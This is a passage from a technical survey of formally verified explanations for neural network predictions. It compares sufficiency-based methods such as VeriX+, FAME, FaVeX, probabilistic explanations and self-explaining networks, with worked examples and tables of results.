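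The results also count against *FAME*'s rule that a smaller explanation is strictly better, at least for comparing models. Carter and colleagues found that randomly blanking a fifth of the pixels in training and testing made explanations larger. The blanking also raised one network's accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs from 69.4 to 75.5 per cent, but lowered it by about 1.5 points on clean ones. An auditor who chose the network with the smallest explanations could end up with the less reliable one.

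### A list cut short

Some image classifiers explain a prediction by pointing to similar examples. One design, ProtoPNet, stores prototypes, which are parts of training images that are typical of some class. For a new image, it measures how closely each prototype resembles the most similar part of the image. It multiplies these similarities by learned weights, adds up the results for each class, and predicts the class with the highest total. It then shows the user the most similar prototypes, up to a number the developers fix in advance.

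*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows how a small explanation can mislead, using the example of a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Similarity to the image | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
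| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. If the network shows only one prototype, the explanation is the royal's beak. But another image could have the same similarity of 8 to the royal's beak, along with similarities of 6 to the emperor's beak and 7 to its neck patch. The total for emperor would be 137, so the network would predict an emperor penguin and give the same explanation.

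Soria and colleagues fix the list by lengthening it until it guarantees the prediction. Any prototype left off the list must have a similarity between 0 and the lowest value on the list. Their program gives each omitted prototype whichever of these two values most favours a rival class. If the original class still scores higher than every rival, the list is sufficient. Otherwise, the program adds the next most similar prototype and repeats the check.

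With only the royal's beak on the list, the other similarities could be as high as 8. In the worst case, emperor gets 216 and royal gets 120, so the list is insufficient. The program then adds the emperor's neck patch, which has a similarity of 3. The remaining similarities can now be at most 3, and the worst case is 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the list is sufficient. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it completes the explanation because its low similarity limits how much evidence for an emperor penguin the list could be leaving out.

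The researchers trained networks on seven collections of images, starting with ten prototypes per class, and measured how long the list had to be.

| Images | Prototypes at the start | Needed, correct predictions | Needed, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
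| Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original explanations, which show ten prototypes, are misleading for these networks. The averages don't quite establish that. Correctly classified cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so many of those images may have needed ten or fewer. For birds and flowers, though, ten is clearly far too few in typical cases. Those explanations mislead because the developers fixed the number of prototypes without checking whether it was enough.

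The full lists may be longer than necessary. The program allows every combination of similarities within the limits, including some that no image could produce. For example, part of an image can't be very close to two prototypes that are far from each other. When the program took these distances into account on CIFAR-10, the average explanation shrank from 41.4 items to 8.7. The same method didn't help enough on larger images, where an explanation has to specify which part of the image resembles which prototype. Explanations needed an average of 671 such pairs for correctly classified birds and all 98,000 for wrong predictions. The researchers concede that explanations with thousands of items are probably too big for people to use.

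They also suggest that a large explanation could signal an uncertain prediction, since wrong predictions needed longer lists on every collection where they had any to measure. Carter and colleagues found the opposite with pixel subsets, which were consistently smaller for wrong predictions than for correct ones. A prototype list has to rule out every rival class, which probably takes more items when the winning class is only slightly ahead, whereas a pixel subset only has to push the network's confidence above a threshold while the rest of the image is blank. An overseer who treated unusually long explanations as a warning would catch errors in the prototype networks but miss them in the networks Carter and colleagues studied.

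## What does it cost to make a proven explanation small?

Even a single check that a set of features is sufficient can take a lot of computation, and finding a small explanation requires many such checks. A minimal explanation takes about one check per feature, so a 784-pixel image needs about 784 checks. A minimum explanation is even harder to find, so the main programs for neural networks instead compute a minimal one or something close to it.

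### Why the guarantee is expensive

Each check must determine whether a counterexample exists. Most networks in this field use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) starts from the known result that this problem is NP-complete for such networks. Given which hidden units are on in a counterexample, a program can quickly confirm that one exists, because the network is linear once the on-off pattern is fixed. But 100 hidden units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, and no known algorithm avoids an exponential search in every case. An explanation is sufficient when no counterexample exists, so deciding sufficiency is co-NP-complete.

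These results describe the worst case, and many checks are quick. In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an average check took about 0.16 seconds on a small network for handwritten digits and 0.45 seconds on one for traffic signs. The total time therefore depends as much on the number of checks as on the difficulty of each.

Finding a minimum explanation requires searching over sets of features as well as checking that a set is sufficient for every permitted input. Deciding whether a sufficient explanation with at most k features exists is in Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. For networks with on-off inputs, the problem is complete for that class, meaning it is as hard as any problem in it. The search would be hard even if each check were instant, because the number of ways to choose 100 pixels from 784 has more than 120 digits.

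This difficulty doesn't arise in the braking example, because the network has a single unit and the readings all range from 0 to 1. We can fix the reading with the largest weight, then the next largest, and stop as soon as the vehicle is certain to brake. The result is always a minimum explanation. This shortcut doesn't work in networks with hidden layers, where the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others.

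### How far from the minimum?

Two minimal explanations of one prediction can differ greatly in size. Suppose a network answers "yes" if the first pixel of a 784-pixel image is bright, or if all the other 783 are. When every pixel is bright, the first pixel alone is a minimal explanation. The other 783 together are also minimal, because the first pixel is already free to vary, and letting any one of the 783 vary too could change the answer to "no". Minimality only means that no feature can be removed from the set, so a much smaller set may still exist. The deletion algorithm reaches the large set only if it tries removing the first pixel before any other.

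An overseer who has one minimal explanation therefore can't tell how much smaller another might be. Bassan and Katz found a way to limit the uncertainty. Every sufficient explanation contains all the necessary features. It also contains at least one feature from every contrastive pair, meaning two features that can flip the label together but not separately. This gives a lower bound on the size of the minimum explanation:

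lower bound = number of necessary features + fewest features that include at least one from every contrastive pair.

The braking decision has no necessary feature, and the lidar belongs to both contrastive pairs, so the lower bound is 0 + 1 = 1. If the deletion algorithm returns {lidar}, its size equals the bound, so it is a minimum explanation. If the algorithm returns {camera, radar}, the overseer knows that this explanation is at most twice as large as necessary.

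These extra checks are relatively easy because nearly every feature stays fixed, but there are many of them, since 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs. For each of two networks, Bassan and Katz ran this search alongside the deletion algorithm on the 100 images the network was least confident about, for up to an hour per image. On average, the explanation was at most 1.61 times the minimum size for handwritten digits and 1.19 times for pictures of clothing. The true ratios may be lower, because checking larger groups of features could raise the lower bound and the program only approximated the number of features needed to cover the pairs.

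They also proposed explaining predictions with bundles, which are groups of features that the program fixes or frees together. For a photograph, a standard segmentation program can divide the pixels into patches of similar colour. The deletion algorithm then needs one check per patch. The pixels in the chosen patches together form an ordinary sufficient explanation, because every pixel in the other patches can still vary independently.

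Bundles can force unneeded features into the explanation. Suppose the vehicle's engineers put the lidar and camera in one bundle and the radar in another. The radar alone doesn't guarantee braking, so the explanation is the first bundle, which includes the camera even though the lidar is enough. In the experiments, every bundle run finished within the hour, but the guarantee relative to the smallest set of pixels became weaker, by 352 per cent for digits and 39 per cent for clothing. Bassan and Katz found the bundle explanations easier to understand, but they judged this from sample images and didn't test other people.

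### Trying features in a better order

The order of deletion determines which minimal explanation the algorithm finds, so choosing a good order is the way to make an explanation smaller with the least computation. The original VeriX program ranked pixels by setting each to black, or inverting it, and measuring how the network's confidence changed. But the proof usually covers only small changes of up to ε, and a pixel that matters when it turns black may hardly matter when its brightness shifts by 1 per cent.

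VeriX+, Wu and colleagues' successor to VeriX, ranks pixels using the same range of changes that the proof will cover. It lets each pixel in turn vary by up to ε, keeps the others fixed, and computes a lower bound on the predicted label's score. It then tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first. For the braking decision, this gives the order radar, camera, lidar, the same as VeriX.

On the larger of two traffic-sign networks, this order reduced the average explanation from 569 pixels to about 356. On a similar network for digits, it reduced the average much less, from 105.7 pixels to 100.8.

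A label can also lose because a rival's score rises, but the VeriX+ ranking ignores this. Suppose the predicted label scores 10 and its rival 8. Changing one pixel might lower both scores by 1, which leaves the lead at 2. Changing another might raise only the rival's score, by 1.5, which cuts the lead to 0.5. VeriX+ would free the second pixel first, even though only that pixel reduces the lead. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) ranks pixels by the lead instead. On a small CIFAR-10 network, its best version reduced the average explanation from 222.7 pixels to 204.2. But on digits, the VeriX+ order gave 77.5 pixels and the paper's two versions gave 82.7 and 102.4, so neither ranking is always better.

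### Checking features in batches

In a good order, most of the features that can be freed come first, so VeriX+ uses a form of binary search. It first checks whether the first half of the features can all be freed together. If the proof succeeds, it frees that half and moves on to the second. If a proof fails, it splits that half and repeats the process.

Suppose only the last two of 64 features have to stay. The program frees the first 32 in one check, fails on the other 32, frees the first 16 of those, and so on, finishing after 12 checks instead of 64. The explanation is the same as before, because the program still decides about the features in the original order. But if all 64 features have to stay, almost every batch fails and the search takes 95 checks. Batches therefore save the most time when the explanation is small.

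VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an older algorithm that sometimes changes the order in which it tries to free features. When it can't free the first half, it tries the second half before splitting either one. Suppose a vehicle brakes if the lidar detects an obstacle or if the camera, radar and sonar all detect it. If the sensors are tried in that order, deleting one at a time frees the lidar and then has to keep the other three. QuickXplain first tries to free the lidar and camera together, which fails. It then frees the radar and sonar, followed by the camera, and keeps only the lidar.

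This flexibility helps most when the original order is poor. With the old VeriX order, QuickXplain reduced the average traffic-sign explanation from 569 pixels to 506. With the new order, it reduced the average by only half a pixel and increased the time from 251 to 330 seconds.

VeriX+ also saves time within each check. To prove that the label can't change, the verifier has to rule out every other label separately. VeriX+ starts with the labels that have the highest scores, since a counterexample is most likely to produce one of them, and stops as soon as it can't rule one out. This alone cut the time for the traffic-sign network from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds without changing the explanations.

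The table compares the original VeriX with the binary-search version of VeriX+. Sizes are in pixels, or in word tokens for film reviews.

| Task | VeriX | VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 105.7, 439 s | 100.8, 42 s |
| Traffic signs | 569.0, 1,898 s | 355.8, 251 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 664.8, 1,617 s | 553.5, 371 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 150.2, 749 s | 91.2, 378 s |
| Film reviews | 20.0, 161 s | 15.0, 37 s |

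The averages for film reviews look better than they should because Wu and colleagues, who used only reviews of more than 500 tokens, left out any whose explanation had 50 tokens or more. The averages therefore don't show how often a long review needs a long explanation.

### Making each check cheaper

Other methods reduce the work inside the verifier. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* describes a method that first passes ranges of values through the network, which is fast but imprecise. If the ranges are enough to prove that a feature can be left out of the explanation, the program doesn't need the exact solver. If they aren't, they may still show that some hidden units are always on or always off. Fixing each such unit removes a yes-or-no variable from the solver's problem, which halves the number of on-off patterns. The combined method reduced computing time by up to 89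 per cent, mainly on the larger networks tested.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues replace the network with a smaller one. Their program merges hidden units that behave similarly and gives each merged unit a range wide enough to include the values of all the units it replaces, so an explanation that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

Their toy network with three inputs, which predicts class 2, illustrates the steps. With the second and third features fixed, the first two hidden units take values from 3 to 5 and the third takes values from 6 to 7. The program merges all three into one unit with values from 3 to 7. The score for class 1 then lies between 12 and 28, and the score for class 2 between 31 and 59. These ranges are wider than the original network's, but they still don't overlap, so the explanation is valid.

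Next, the program tries fixing only the third feature. The merged network now gives 4–28 for class 1 and 17–59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, possibly because of the merging, so the program separates one hidden unit and leaves the other two merged. The ranges narrow to 8–22 for class 1 and 37–55 for class 2. They no longer overlap, which proves that the third feature alone is sufficient.

When a check on the smaller network fails, the program runs the apparent counterexample through the original network. If the label changes there too, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the program separates more units and tries again. Given enough time, it reaches the same minimal explanation as the ordinary deletion algorithm.

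FaVeX, the program by De Palma and colleagues, saves work by reusing earlier checks. Its verifier repeatedly splits a hard problem into two cases, one with a hidden unit on and one with it off, until it can settle each case. Successive checks usually differ by only one feature, so FaVeX starts the next check from the cases it already worked out. It also searches for counterexamples by starting from the input that came closest to changing the label last time and varying only the newly freed feature. Bassan and Katz had used a similar shortcut.

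FaVeX begins with binary search but switches to checking features one at a time once a check on a single feature fails, because later batches will probably contain features that have to stay in the explanation. The table shows how each step reduced the average time on two networks with 100 hidden units. The explanations stayed almost exactly the same size, at about 287 pixels for traffic signs and 204 for photographs.

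| Method | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 688 s | 468 s |
| Binary search | 477 s | 198 s |
| ... and reusing earlier cases | 275 s | 111 s |
| ... and the narrower search for counterexamples | 55 s | 25 s |
| ... and switching to single features (FaVeX) | 30 s | 14 s |

Finding counterexamples faster saved the most time. Proving that a feature can be removed makes the explanation smaller, but proving the explanation minimal also requires a counterexample for every feature that remains.

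### Freeing many features with one calculation

All of these methods still depend on the order in which they process the features. *FAME* avoids choosing an order by estimating how much each feature could affect the prediction, then letting as many features vary as possible without changing it.

It isn't safe to test features separately and free all those that pass. The vehicle still brakes if only the lidar drops to 0, or only the camera, but not if both do. FAME therefore adds up the possible damage. It uses a linear bound on how far each rival label can catch up with the predicted one. Let bᵢ be the predicted label's guaranteed lead over rival i at the original input, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that freeing feature j can take from that lead. All the features in a set A can be freed together if

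the sum of cᵢⱼ over all j in A ≤ bᵢ, for every rival i.

The braking score is 6 and the threshold is 2.5, so the score can fall by 3.5 before it reaches the threshold. Freeing the radar can lower the score by up to 1, the camera by up to 2 and the lidar by up to 3. The radar and camera are the only pair whose combined effect, 3, is less than 3.5. Both can therefore be freed with a single calculation, which leaves {lidar} as the explanation.

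With only one rival, the program can free the features that use the least of the budget first. With several, each rival has its own budget, and finding the largest set of features that fits them all is NP-hard. FAME instead uses a quick rule. It calculates the largest share of any budget that each feature would use, then frees the feature whose largest share is smallest. Suppose the budgets are 10 and 20, and three features would use 2 and 8, 7 and 4, and 3 and 3. Their largest shares are 40, 70 and 30 per cent, so the third feature is freed first. The first feature then still fits, but the second doesn't. In the experiments, this rule kept at most about nine more features on average than an exact solver, and it was 9 to 12 times faster.

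FAME's linear bounds become less accurate as more features vary, so it works in rounds. In each round, it calculates the bounds for a smaller region in which only a limited number of features may change, then frees a batch no larger than that limit. When it can free no more batches, it tests the remaining features individually. The resulting explanation is sufficient but may not be minimal, because a more precise verifier might free more features. An optional last stage uses VeriX+ with an exact verifier to make it minimal.

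The table gives average explanation sizes and times for two types of network. In a fully connected network, every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, while in a convolutional network, each unit in the early layers receives input from only a small patch.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated rounds | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280, 13.9 s | 448, 0.4 s | 225, 8.8 s | 224, 13.7 s |
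| Digits, convolutional | 160, 56.7 s | 190, 0.5 s | 122, 5.6 s | 114, 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313, 56.2 s | 243, 1.0 s | 333, 5.3 s | 333, 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338, 185.0 s | 379, 1.4 s | 322, 7.4 s | 322, 138.1 s |

On the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME took 7.4 seconds to find explanations averaging 322 pixels, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds to find explanations averaging 338. Running FAME's exact last stage raised its total time to 138 seconds and left the average size unchanged. An overseer who only needs a valid explanation of about that size would gain little from running that stage to prove the explanation minimal.

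The fully connected traffic-sign network is an exception because FAME's final explanations were larger than those from VeriX+, averaging 333 pixels against 313. FAME's first round alone produced explanations averaging 243 pixels, which is strange because later rounds can only free more features and so make explanations smaller. The averages may come from different sets of images.

FAME's size advantage is also less certain than its speed advantage. On the fully connected digit network, VeriX+'s explanations averaged 280 pixels in these tests but 179.5 in Wu and colleagues' own, with the same ε. On the convolutional digit network, the averages were 160 and 100.8. Compared with Wu and colleagues' figures for VeriX+, FAME's explanations are larger on both digit networks and smaller on the convolutional traffic-sign network. The choice of test images might explain much of the discrepancy between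 the two sets of results. Wu and colleagues report averages of both 355 and 275 pixels for the same version of VeriX+ on the same traffic-sign network, in two different comparisons. A difference of 20 or 30 pixels between papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### Stopping early

The deletion algorithm can stop at any moment and still return a valid explanation, because it frees a feature only after proving that the remaining ones are sufficient. Any feature it hasn't reached is still fixed, so stopping early leaves unneeded features in the explanation.

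Faster checks produce smaller explanations in the same time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues limited their method and the standard one to 100 seconds per digit, 1,000 seconds per CIFAR-10 photograph and 10,000 seconds per traffic sign.

| Images | Standard method | Merged networks |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 409 pixels | 204 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 449 pixels | 308 pixels |
| Traffic signs | 502 pixels | 231 pixels |

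Without a time limit, both methods would have found the same explanations, so the extra 205 pixels for digits come from the time limit, not from how the network classifies digits. An overseer who compares the sizes of two explanations needs to know that both programs had the same amount of time.

The experiment also shows why the merged network's size has to change during the search. When Bassan and colleagues kept it at 10 per cent of the original, the average digit explanation had 507 pixels, because the ranges were too wide to prove much. At 90 per cent, the average was 373 pixels, because each check was slow. The best fixed size was 50 per cent, which gave 286 pixels. Starting small and adding detail only where a proof needed it reduced the average to 204.

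On larger networks, the verifier may run out of time on every feature it keeps. De Palma and colleagues tested a digit network with about 230,000 hidden units and allowed 60 seconds per check. Under the standard definition, explanations contained 452 pixels and took about four hours per image, and the program found no counterexamples. The explanations were valid, but the checks didn't show that any of the 452 pixels was necessary.

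De Palma and colleagues therefore propose dividing the features into three groups: those the verifier has proved it can free, those for which it has found a counterexample, and those it couldn't decide. The last two groups together form the explanation. Unlike the standard method, theirs lets the undecided features vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

A small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features illustrates this. Under the standard method, the verifier frees features 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for feature 6, runs out of time on feature 7, frees feature 8 and runs out of time again on feature 9. The explanation is therefore {6, 7, 9}. Under the new method, feature 7 is allowed to vary after the verifier runs out of time on it, and the verifier then finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. The explanation becomes {6, 7, 8, 9}, with 7 marked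 as undecided. It is one feature larger, and feature 8 is unnecessary as long as feature 7 stays fixed.

On the large digit network, the new method took 74 minutes per image. The average explanation had 457 pixels, of which 207 had counterexamples and 249 were undecided. These averages come from only three images.

The proof covers only the full set of 457 pixels, so an overseer can't rely on the 207 alone. If a better verifier could prove that the 207 were sufficient by themselves, they would form a minimal explanation, because each already has a counterexample. Until then, they are a useful guide to where the network is sensitive, so an investigator could examine them first.

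### Changing the network instead

Developers can also train a network so that its predictions have smaller explanations. Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary digit-recognition network with one that had undergone adversarial training, which includes images altered to fool the network. Among correctly classified images, the share for which no pixel had to be fixed rose from 4 to 52.3 per cent. For the rest, the average explanation shrank from 177 pixels to 128. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.76 to 92.85 per cent.

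The explanations here are smaller because the network's behaviour has really changed, and brightness shifts of up to 5 per cent now disturb it less. Carter and colleagues found the opposite when they trained networks on partly blanked images. One network became more reliable on corrupted photographs, but its explanations grew. They measured how many pixels a network needs when the rest are blank, whereas the size of a formal explanation is the number of pixels that must stay fixed when the rest shift slightly. A developer who trains for small formal explanations is therefore mainly training for stability within ε, and an auditor would still have to test the network against larger changes.

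## Can a weaker guarantee buy a shorter explanation?

A sufficient explanation has to hold for every permitted input, so a few rare exceptions can force many extra features into it. In an invented example from *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026), a sufficient explanation of a bank's decision to approve a loan might need six facts about the applicant, including citizenship and the age of the account. But of the applicants who share just two of those facts, income and the ratio of debt to income, 98 per cent might also be approved.

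Probabilistic sufficiency allows exceptions up to a stated share. A set S is sufficient at threshold τ when

precision(S) ≥ τ,

where precision is the measure that Anchors estimates by sampling: the probability that the label stays the same when the features in S are fixed and the input is otherwise random.

For the braking decision, suppose each sensor independently reads 0 or 1 with equal probability. The vehicle brakes if the lidar reads 1, or if the camera and radar both do. The table gives the share of cases in which it still brakes when only some readings are held fixed and the others vary. The last column is for a different braking decision, in which the lidar and camera read 1 but the radar read 0.

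| Readings held | All three read 1 | Radar read 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| radar | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| camera | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| camera, radar | 1 | 1/2 |
| lidar, with or without others | 1 | 1 |

When all three sensors read 1, a program that had found the explanation {camera, radar} could drop the radar if the overseer accepted an explanation that holds in 75 per cent of cases. The minimum explanation, {lidar}, has only one feature and holds in every case. A weaker guarantee can shorten it only if the overseer accepts a threshold of 62.5 per cent or less, in which case no reading needs to be fixed.

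### Why deletion can fail

In the last column, the vehicle brakes in three out of four cases when the camera is fixed at 1, but in only one out of two when the radar is also fixed at 0. A radar reading of 0 makes braking less likely, and fixing it excludes the cases where the radar reads 1. Fixing another feature removes some counterexamples but also some inputs that keep the label, so the probability of keeping the label can rise or fall.

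This breaks the deletion algorithm, because a single pass is enough only if a feature that must be kept at one step stays necessary at every later step. Suppose the radar read 0 and the threshold is 60 per cent. The algorithm first drops the lidar, which leaves {camera, radar} at 50 per cent, so it puts the lidar back. It then drops the camera and the radar and returns {lidar}. But the empty set also meets the threshold, at 62.5 per cent, so the lidar is no longer needed.

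A second pass would catch this mistake. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for linear models like this one with independently varying features, a set is minimal whenever no single feature can be dropped.

That isn't true of all models. Suppose a network monitors two valves, each equally likely to be closed, half open or fully open, and outputs "normal" if both are fully open or neither is. Both are currently fully open. If only one valve is held fully open, the output stays "normal" in a third of cases, because the other valve has to be fully open too. If neither is held, the output is "normal" in five cases out of nine. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the program can't drop either valve alone, but it could drop both together.

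### Finding the smallest set

Accepting slightly less than certainty can make an explanation much shorter. In Subercaseaux and colleagues' linear classifier with 1,000 on-off features, a sufficient explanation of the "yes" needs the first feature and 250 others. If every feature is equally likely to be on or off, the first feature alone gives a "yes" with a probability above 99.9999 per cent. The classifier would answer "no" only if fewer than 250 of the other 999 features were on, and the expected number is about 500.

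Even for linear models, no known algorithm computes these probabilities exactly in a reasonable time, so Subercaseaux and colleagues let the threshold move by a small amount, at most ε. Their program scores each feature by how far flipping it would move the total towards the opposite answer, then sorts the features from highest score to lowest. Adding features in this order never lowers the probability, because the helpful ones come first and the probability reaches 1 before any harmful ones are added. A binary search can therefore find the smallest number of features that reaches the threshold, using random inputs to estimate the probability at each step.

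A sampling error matters only when the true probability is very close to the threshold. The program makes this unlikely by picking its threshold at random within ε of the requested one. For the braking decision with the radar at 0 and a threshold near 60 per cent, this search would find the empty set, which the single deletion pass missed.

The method works only for on-off features that are equally likely to be on or off, and it can be slow. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and a failure setting of 0.01, its formula requires more than 100 million random inputs per step. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that raising the threshold slightly can multiply the size of the smallest explanation by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features.

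For neural networks, the weaker guarantee makes the smallest explanation harder to find, at least in theory. An ordinary check only has to determine whether any counterexample exists, while a probabilistic check has to determine how many there are. According to the known results listed by Koriche and colleagues, the search is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, which computer scientists believe is much harder than NP-complete.

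Estimating the probability for one set is much easier. About 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, however large the network is. An overseer can therefore check a proposed probabilistic explanation with little computation, but can't be sure that it is close to the smallest.

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) compare explanations of a single prediction with explanations of a model's average behaviour. For single predictions, they show that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find even a minimal probabilistic explanation of a neural network. This holds even when the distribution is just a fixed data set. Earlier work had shown the same for decision trees whose features vary independently, although minimal ordinary explanations of trees are easy to find.

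The average version is much easier. It takes the probability that a set of features keeps the label and averages it over all inputs the model might receive. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another feature never lowers this average, so deletion works again. When the average is taken over a fixed data set, deletion finds a minimal set in polynomial time for any model that is quick to run.

In the braking example, holding the camera fixed gives an average probability of 56.25 per cent over the eight possible inputs, and holding the radar fixed as well raises it to 62.5 per cent. But for the decision where the radar read 0, also holding the radar fixed lowers the probability from 75 to 50 per cent. An auditor could use the average version to find out which sensors the vehicle relies on overall, but not to justify any particular decision.

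### Training a network to explain itself

Another way to get short explanations is to change the network. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network to output an explanation along with each prediction, a method they call sufficient subset training. Besides scoring the labels, the network gives every feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features whose numbers are at least 0.5 form the explanation.

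During training, each input goes through the network twice. The second time, the features in the explanation keep their values and the program replaces the rest. Training then minimises

total loss = prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss.

The prediction loss penalises wrong labels on the original input. The faithfulness loss penalises any difference between the network's labels on the original and altered inputs. The size loss is the sum of the numbers assigned to the features, so a higher ξ favours smaller explanations. The researchers set λ to 1 and adjusted ξ.

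The replacement values, which can be fixed (such as black pixels) or random, determine what kind of sufficiency the network learns. For images, the main experiments used an adversarial attack, which changes the free pixels by up to 0.12 in ten steps, each chosen to push the network towards a different label. The table gives the share of pixels in the explanation, followed by the share of explanations that survived this attack. The Anchors and SIS results are for ordinary networks. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs.

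| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98%, 97.5% | 20.88%, 86.5% | 20.29%, 88.9% |
| SIS | 2.35%, 98.1% | 0.87%, 84.6% | 0.15%, 77.3% |
| Sufficient subset training | 1.42%, 99.3% | 12.99%, 90.4% | 0.46%, 80.9% |

The trained network produced an ImageNet explanation in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while Anchors took two minutes and SIS took more than four. Accuracy rose by 0.15 per cent on digits but fell by 1.96 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 per cent on ImageNet. Training on ImageNet took about 80 hours instead of 21.

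None of these explanations is proven, because a ten-step attack can miss counterexamples. Anchors passed this test on 97.5 per cent of digits. In the earlier experiment, a verifier confirmed only 25 per cent of its explanations, even though pixels could change by only 0.01. The networks differed, but the large gap is a good reason not to treat 99.3 per cent as a verified figure. On a small network, a verifier could check each explanation with one query instead of the hundreds that deletion needs. If the check failed, the overseer would have a counterexample but no valid explanation.

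An explanation of a digit contains about 11 pixels, but the other pixels can change by at most 0.12. The digit therefore remains clearly visible, and the network doesn't recognise it from those 11 pixels alone. Part of the reduction in size may come from training against attacks, which shrank formal explanations in Wu and colleagues' tests. An auditor should also check that the choice of pixels doesn't encode the label, as it did in L2X.

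Explanations grew when the rest of the input could change more. On CIFAR-10, when the free pixels could take random values across the full range of brightness, the explanations contained 50.75 per cent of the pixels. Even then, the label stayed the same in only 15.95 per cent of cases, little better than chance with ten labels. For film reviews with random replacement words, the explanations contained about half the text, and 95.67 per cent of them preserved the label.

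### A model that is easier to prove things about

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* keeps the proof and restricts the network instead. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

An additive model predicts "yes" if its score is at least 0. Each feature's contribution fᵢ can be a complicated curve, but it doesn't depend on the other features. The worst-case losses from freeing several features therefore add up, and the total is exact if each loss is exact. FAME uses the same kind of sum for ordinary networks, but its individual losses are only upper limits.

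To find a minimum explanation of a "yes", the program first ranks the features by their worst-case losses, meaning the most each could lower the score. It then frees features in order, starting with the smallest loss, and stops before the total loss could change the answer. The ranking requires only loss ranges that don't overlap, not exact losses.

Suppose the verifier has shown that the largest drop in score from freeing income is between 0 and 4 points, and from freeing debt between 3 and 5. The program then uses the verifier to check whether freeing income could lower the score by more than 2 points. If it can't, income must come before debt, because its largest drop is at most 2 points and debt's is at least 3. The program can then stop refining their ranges. Each query halves a range, and the program can refine the ranges of all the features at the same time.

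Once the ranking is complete, a binary search finds how many features the program can free. For 23 features, this takes about five checks of the full model instead of 23. The result is a minimum explanation because no other set of the same size could prevent a larger loss.

The experiments covered three data sets, with 50 predictions each, and compared the new method with ordinary deletion in two orders. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time.

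| Data set | Features | New method | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4.00, 36 s | 16.58, 635 s | 16.27, 637 s |
| Loan repayment | 20 | 3.76, 133 s | 12.42, 474 s | 3.82, 408 s |
| Creditworthiness | 23 | 5.59, 318 s | 15.60, 146 s | 9.45, 250 s |

The difference in size on the breast cancer data is probably due more to the time limit than to the difference between minimal and minimum explanations. Deletion took longer on average than the 600-second limit, so many runs must have stopped with unneeded features still in the explanation. On the loan data, deletion in a good order produced explanations that were on average within a tenth of a feature of the minimum size, but it took three times as long. On the creditworthiness data, the new method was the slowest of the three. The averages also leave out trivial cases, such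 as explanations that contained every feature.

The experiments also tested how much shorter the explanations would be without proof. When the program used 1,000 evenly spaced samples instead of each verifier query, the average explanation shrank from 3.76 features to 2.67 on the loan data, and from 5.59 to 3.04 on the creditworthiness data. The program took 5 to 7 seconds. But a verifier could confirm only 31 per cent of these explanations on the loan data and 25 per cent on the creditworthiness data because, according to the paper, sampling can miss peaks and dips in the curves.

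An additive model cannot represent interactions between inputs. For example, it couldn't learn the rule that two valves are "normal" if both are fully open or neither is, because the effect of opening one depends on the other. The additive models in the experiments were 97.37 per cent accurate on breast cancer and 94.92 per cent on loan repayment, but only 69.02 per cent on creditworthiness. Before choosing an additive model, an overseer should compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary network on the same data.

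### Which exceptions matter

The accuracy lost by changing a model is easy to measure before deployment. The loss from accepting a probabilistic explanation is harder to judge, because the probability depends on an assumed distribution. The table shows this for the explanation {camera} when all three sensors read 1. This explanation fails only if the lidar and radar both read 0.

| How often the lidar and radar read 0 | {camera} keeps the vehicle braking |
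|---|---|
| Each half the time, independently | 75% |
| Each one time in ten, independently | 99% |
| Each one time in ten, always together | 90% |

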